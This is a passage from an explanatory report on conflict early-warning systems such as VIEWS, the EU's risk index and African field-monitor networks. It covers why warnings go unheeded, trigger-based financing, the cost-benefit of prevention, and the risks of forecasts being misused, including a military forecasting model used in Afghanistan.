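However accurate a forecast is, it can help prevent conflict only if someone acts on it, and there is little public evidence that anyone does. PRIO told a funder in February 2026 that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS, partly for internal planning, but that political sensitivities mean it rarely learns how. In 2025 more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS data from the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a UN data site, but download counts don't show how people used the data. PRIO still gave the project the top rating for strengthening its partners' early action, citing VIEWS's position as the leading public system and the fact that it is free to use.

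The more specific public records mostly concern research and data. Germany's foreign ministry paid for the 2023/24 challenge, as Hegre and colleagues acknowledge, and Canada's armed forces are running their own, but PRIO says neither partnership involves operational use of VIEWS forecasts. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked what the Foreign Office was doing to use early warning to stop conflicts from escalating. The minister's only example was £6.24 million for a UN fund that pays for crisis data (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

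*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of policymakers done for an EU workshop. Most used quantitative data regularly, but few used AI tools, because they lacked access, training or trust in the data. Officials at the workshop also wanted to know who was fighting and how many people the violence would affect, which a probability or a death count does not include.

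### The EU's yearly cycle

The European Union has an unusually well-documented process for turning forecasts into decisions. Each year its Global Conflict Risk Index ranks countries by their risk of violence over the next one to four years. Regional specialists and the EU's intelligence centre then add information the index leaves out, such as a new military alliance. *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, published by the EU's security think tank, EUISS, describes the next steps. Senior officials receive a list of 20 countries and choose ten, weighing the EU's interests and influence as well as the risk. Staff analyse each of the ten in depth, visit the country and review the EU's programmes there. The EU monitors each country for more than two years.

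The long horizon suits the EU's tools. A youth employment scheme takes years to have an effect, so a forecast for next month would not help plan one. The Joint Research Centre also tuned its model to miss fewer wars, even if that meant more false alarms, which makes sense when the first response to a warning is only a closer look.

The follow-up is much weaker than the analysis. EU delegations have to report on what they did, but they usually get no extra money and don't have to follow the recommendations. The EU also keeps the names of the ten countries secret, so outsiders cannot check whether its spending follows its warnings.

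### Field monitors in Africa

Two African systems collect their information much closer to the violence. CEWARN belongs to the Intergovernmental Authority on Development, a bloc of states in and around the Horn of Africa, and ECOWARN belongs to the West African bloc ECOWAS. HCSS credits the two organisations with pioneering, from 2003, a generation of systems based entirely in conflict areas, with stronger links to the response. Monitors who live in the region regularly report incidents and early signs of trouble, such as herds moving at an unusual time of year. A monitor who hears of a cattle raid needs no statistical model to alert local elders, who can act before the victims retaliate.

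The weakness of regional early-warning systems is political, because member governments own them. CEWARN began by monitoring cross-border clashes between herders, which governments found easier to discuss than rebellions at home. A monitoring system is least likely to work well when the government that hosts it is preparing to attack its own citizens. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which all face jihadist insurgencies, left ECOWAS in January 2025, so the ECOWAS system has probably lost influence where West Africa most needs it.

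### Money released by a trigger

Aid agencies have tried to remove the delay between warning and response by deciding in advance how to respond. Under the approach that Wagner and Jaime (2020) want to extend to conflict, officials agree on a threshold, a sum of money and a list of actions. When a forecast crosses the threshold, called a *trigger*, the money goes out without further debate.

Triggers work well for storms. In *FSFC*, Torero Cullen, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes a rule for Haiti that pays when a tropical cyclone of category 3 or higher affects more than 500,000 people. At least six storms between 1963 and 2016 would have met it, or about one every nine years. Because frequent events are expensive to insure, FAO's planned Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crises Facility would use its own cash for events that happen every 7 to 25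 years and buy reinsurance for rarer ones.

The VIEWS team is developing a conflict index for the same facility. Suppose an agency sets aside $5 million for Karania's northern province and will release it when the chance of at least 25 deaths there within three months passes 30%. The forecast is 1% at the end of August, 12% at the end of October and 45% at the end of November. In December the money pays for food stocks and cash grants, which help families get through the winter. But the forecast rose only after the fighting did, so the money comes after 40 fighters and 12 villagers have died. A trigger based on the VIEWS forecast for Sudan could have had the same problem, because that forecast jumped only after El Fasher had fallen.

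Conflict is also harder to insure than weather. The Haitian rule relies on decades of storms that arrive at a fairly steady rate, whereas a country may have no war for 30 years and then fighting every month for five years. A government that stands to receive a payment can influence the fighting and the reports about it, but it can't fake a cyclone. Death counts for recent months are also incomplete, so a province could pass the threshold without anyone knowing until the coders revise the data.

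*Assessing the Technical Feasibility of Conflict Prediction for Anticipatory Action*, from the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data, advises against relying on models alone because they are poor at predicting new conflicts and because predicted conflict has no clear connection to humanitarian need. For example, ten deaths on the only road to a market can cause more hunger than a hundred in an empty desert. Bond (2025), a network of British aid charities, also considers fixed triggers better suited to predictable hazards than to conflict.

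Others think the signals are already good enough for some purposes. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* argues that displacement forecasts do not have to predict new wars, only places where the known causes of flight persist or get worse, and that the main problem is a lack of pre-agreed actions and money. The argument is reasonable for existing wars, where forecasts are strongest. But there is still little evidence that such early action helps. Start Network's *Anticipating Conflict*, a review of one aid fund's alerts about conflict displacement and election violence, calls the evidence base nascent.

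The FAO facility had not started paying out when PRIO last reported on it. G7 leaders approved it in 2024, and FAO formally launched it in July 2025, according to Report.az's *FAO introduces financing mechanism for food crises*. That September, FAO (2025) was still seeking $100 million in start-up funds. In February 2026, PRIO wrote that the financing mechanism had not yet launched and that the index was still in research and development.

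FAO says that each dollar spent early can save up to seven, but its examples come from natural disasters. A week before floods in Bangladesh in 2020, for instance, agencies sent $53 to each of 23,000 families. In November 2026, six UN agencies launched a joint platform for funding arranged in advance. FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026) describes the platform as protection against climate shocks and natural hazards. It also reports that funding arranged in advance makes up less than 2% of humanitarian financing worldwide. Funding for conflict is a small part of what has yet to be set up.

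### Why warnings go unheeded

Most warnings don't trigger a response automatically, so somebody has to decide to act. *Warning Without Response*, a New York University commentary by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, explains why this often doesn't happen. Officials ask for more data and more certainty. Current crises take up their money and attention, and in 2025 humanitarian agencies were $32 billion short. Mandates are vague, so it is unclear whose job it is to respond. Even a willing government may have no mediators or funds ready, or may know that violence is coming but not why.

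Rwanda in 1994 is among the best-documented cases. On 11 January Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the UN force there, cabled UN headquarters about an informant who trained militiamen for the ruling party. The informant's superiors had ordered him to register all the Tutsi in the capital, and he suspected the purpose was to kill them. The informant also offered to reveal a weapons store. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons within 36 hours, though he warned that the offer might be a trap.

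UN headquarters refused, saying a raid went beyond the force's mandate, and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose party ran the militia. Three months earlier, 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia, and neither UN officials nor the big powers wanted another such mission. A UN inquiry in 1999 criticised officials for not bringing the cable to the Security Council or following it up.

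The killing in Rwanda began in April and took about 800,000 lives. Two weeks after it began, the Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force, which once had about 2,500 troops, to 270. Doubts about the informant could explain the January decision but not the April one, because the massacres were public knowledge by then. The case therefore supports the view of Monnier and colleagues that weak evidence is not the main problem.

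Their view fits less well for countries that have long been at peace, where most of conflictforecast.org's warnings were false alarms. An official could reasonably ignore such a warning, even though doing so may be a mistake.

EUISS cites several cases in which European money arrived late. In Georgia, specific warnings before the 2008 war did not lead to more spending on crisis prevention, which grew only after the war broke out. The EU made no serious preventive effort in Mali before the 2012 crisis, and its investment in Burkina Faso rose only from 2016, after the violence had begun. This evidence is one-sided because it leaves out countries where no conflict followed the warnings and the EU was right to spend elsewhere.

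### When does acting pay?

A warning does not have to be right most of the time to be worth acting on. Suppose that Karania has a one-in-ten chance of a war that would cost it $20 billion. Acting pays if the expected loss it averts is greater than its cost:

(chance of war) × (share of that risk removed) × (cost of the war) > (cost of acting)

The table compares two invented responses.

| | Mediation | Peacekeeping force for three years |
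|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 million | $3 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | One-fifth | One-half |
| Expected loss averted at a 10% risk | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Lowest risk at which it pays | 1.25% | 30% |

Mediation returns eight times its cost, while the peacekeeping force returns a third of its cost. A 20% chance that a warning is right is therefore more than enough to justify sending mediators to Karania, but too low to justify sending troops. Because the right threshold depends on the response, a risk map can't use a single threshold for both.

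But hardly anyone would see the benefit. If officials sent mediators to 100 countries like Karania, eight would go to war instead of ten. They would have paid for 100 missions and watched eight fail, with no way of knowing which two countries the mediators had kept out of war.

Most of the gains also go to people other than the donor. If a European donor received 5% of the $400 million, through trade and lower refugee costs, it would gain $20 million, less than half of what it spent.

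Monnier and colleagues and Schvitz and colleagues both cite much higher returns from *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, a 2024 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mueller, Rauh, Seimon and Raphael Espinoza. A dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not experienced conflict and up to $103 in those already affected. The conflict trap raises the returns, because preventing one war also prevents the relapses that would have followed.

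Any such estimate depends on the chance of war, its cost and how far prevention lowers the chance. Forecasters and economists can estimate the chance and cost from past wars, but the effect of prevention is much less certain. Participants at the EU workshop noted that there are studies of particular measures, such as power-sharing agreements and job programmes, but no systematic record of past interventions that a model could use.

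The estimate is very sensitive to the third number, the share of risk that mediation removes. For mediation in Karania to return $26 per dollar, it would have to remove 65% of the risk instead of 20%. Even a return of $8 per dollar makes a strong case for cheap prevention. The larger multiples are a poor guide to the return on further spending, especially since three of the paper's four authors run conflictforecast.org and have an interest in showing that warnings are valuable.

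### When prevention succeeds

When a response to a warning prevents a war, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. If a model correctly gives each of 100 provinces a 20% risk of violence, and governments respond in all of them and halve the risk, about 10 provinces will have violence instead of 20. The model will then appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If researchers retrain it on these results, it will give similar provinces a 10% risk. Officials who act only above 15% will stop responding, and violence will return to about 20 provinces.

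So far this is probably a minor problem for VIEWS or CAST, because few governments seem to act on the forecasts. It would become serious if triggers came into wide use. To correct for it, forecasters would need to know what was done, where and when, and compare places that received help with similar places that did not. If an agency can afford to help only half of the provinces above a threshold, it could choose them by lottery, and comparing the two groups would show how much the help achieved.

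A response can also make things worse, which HCSS lists among its ethical concerns. An agency's food stores in a threatened district may attract looters, and a visible deployment of soldiers may prompt a rebel group to strike before more troops arrive.

### Forecasts in the wrong hands

Publishing a forecast can affect the risk it describes. If a public site raises its estimate of Karania's risk of war from 2% to 10%, foreign companies may delay investments, leaving fewer jobs and making it easier for rebels to recruit. The size of this effect is uncertain, since investors already read much of the news that goes into the forecast.

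Governments could do more damage. If the forecast risk for the northern province rose, Karania's rulers might arrest northern politicians, although excluding a group from power is one of the conditions that make rebellion more likely. Where one ethnic group makes up most of a district's population, people can easily read a warning about the district as a warning about the group, even though a forecast for a grid cell names nobody. Keeping forecasts secret would not solve this, because the government most likely to abuse them may have its own forecasts.

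Armies and intelligence agencies want the same tools. Monnier and colleagues write that the systems of international development agencies lag far behind those of the defence and intelligence sector. They mention Gotham, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines forecasts with recommended responses.

The United States used a system called Raven Sentry to forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff in Kabul, described it in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. As American troops left, they lost many of their human sources, so a small team built a model on news reports, social media, commercial satellite images and records of past attacks. It looked for conditions that had come before earlier attacks, which were more likely in dry weather above 4°C with little moonlight.

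Spahr reports that Raven Sentry was about 70% accurate by October 2020, roughly as good as human analysts and much faster. Without a definition, that figure is hard to interpret. It could be the share of warnings that proved correct, which would be impressive, or the share of all predictions that were correct, which might not be. Raven Sentry also had the easier task of forecasting within a war already under way, with records that went back decades.

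The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021. A commander could have used its warnings to protect a town or to attack first, and the forecasts did not determine which. Spahr also expects opponents to learn how to deceive such systems by corrupting their input data. The same could happen to a public system that relies on news reports, particularly once money depends on its forecasts.
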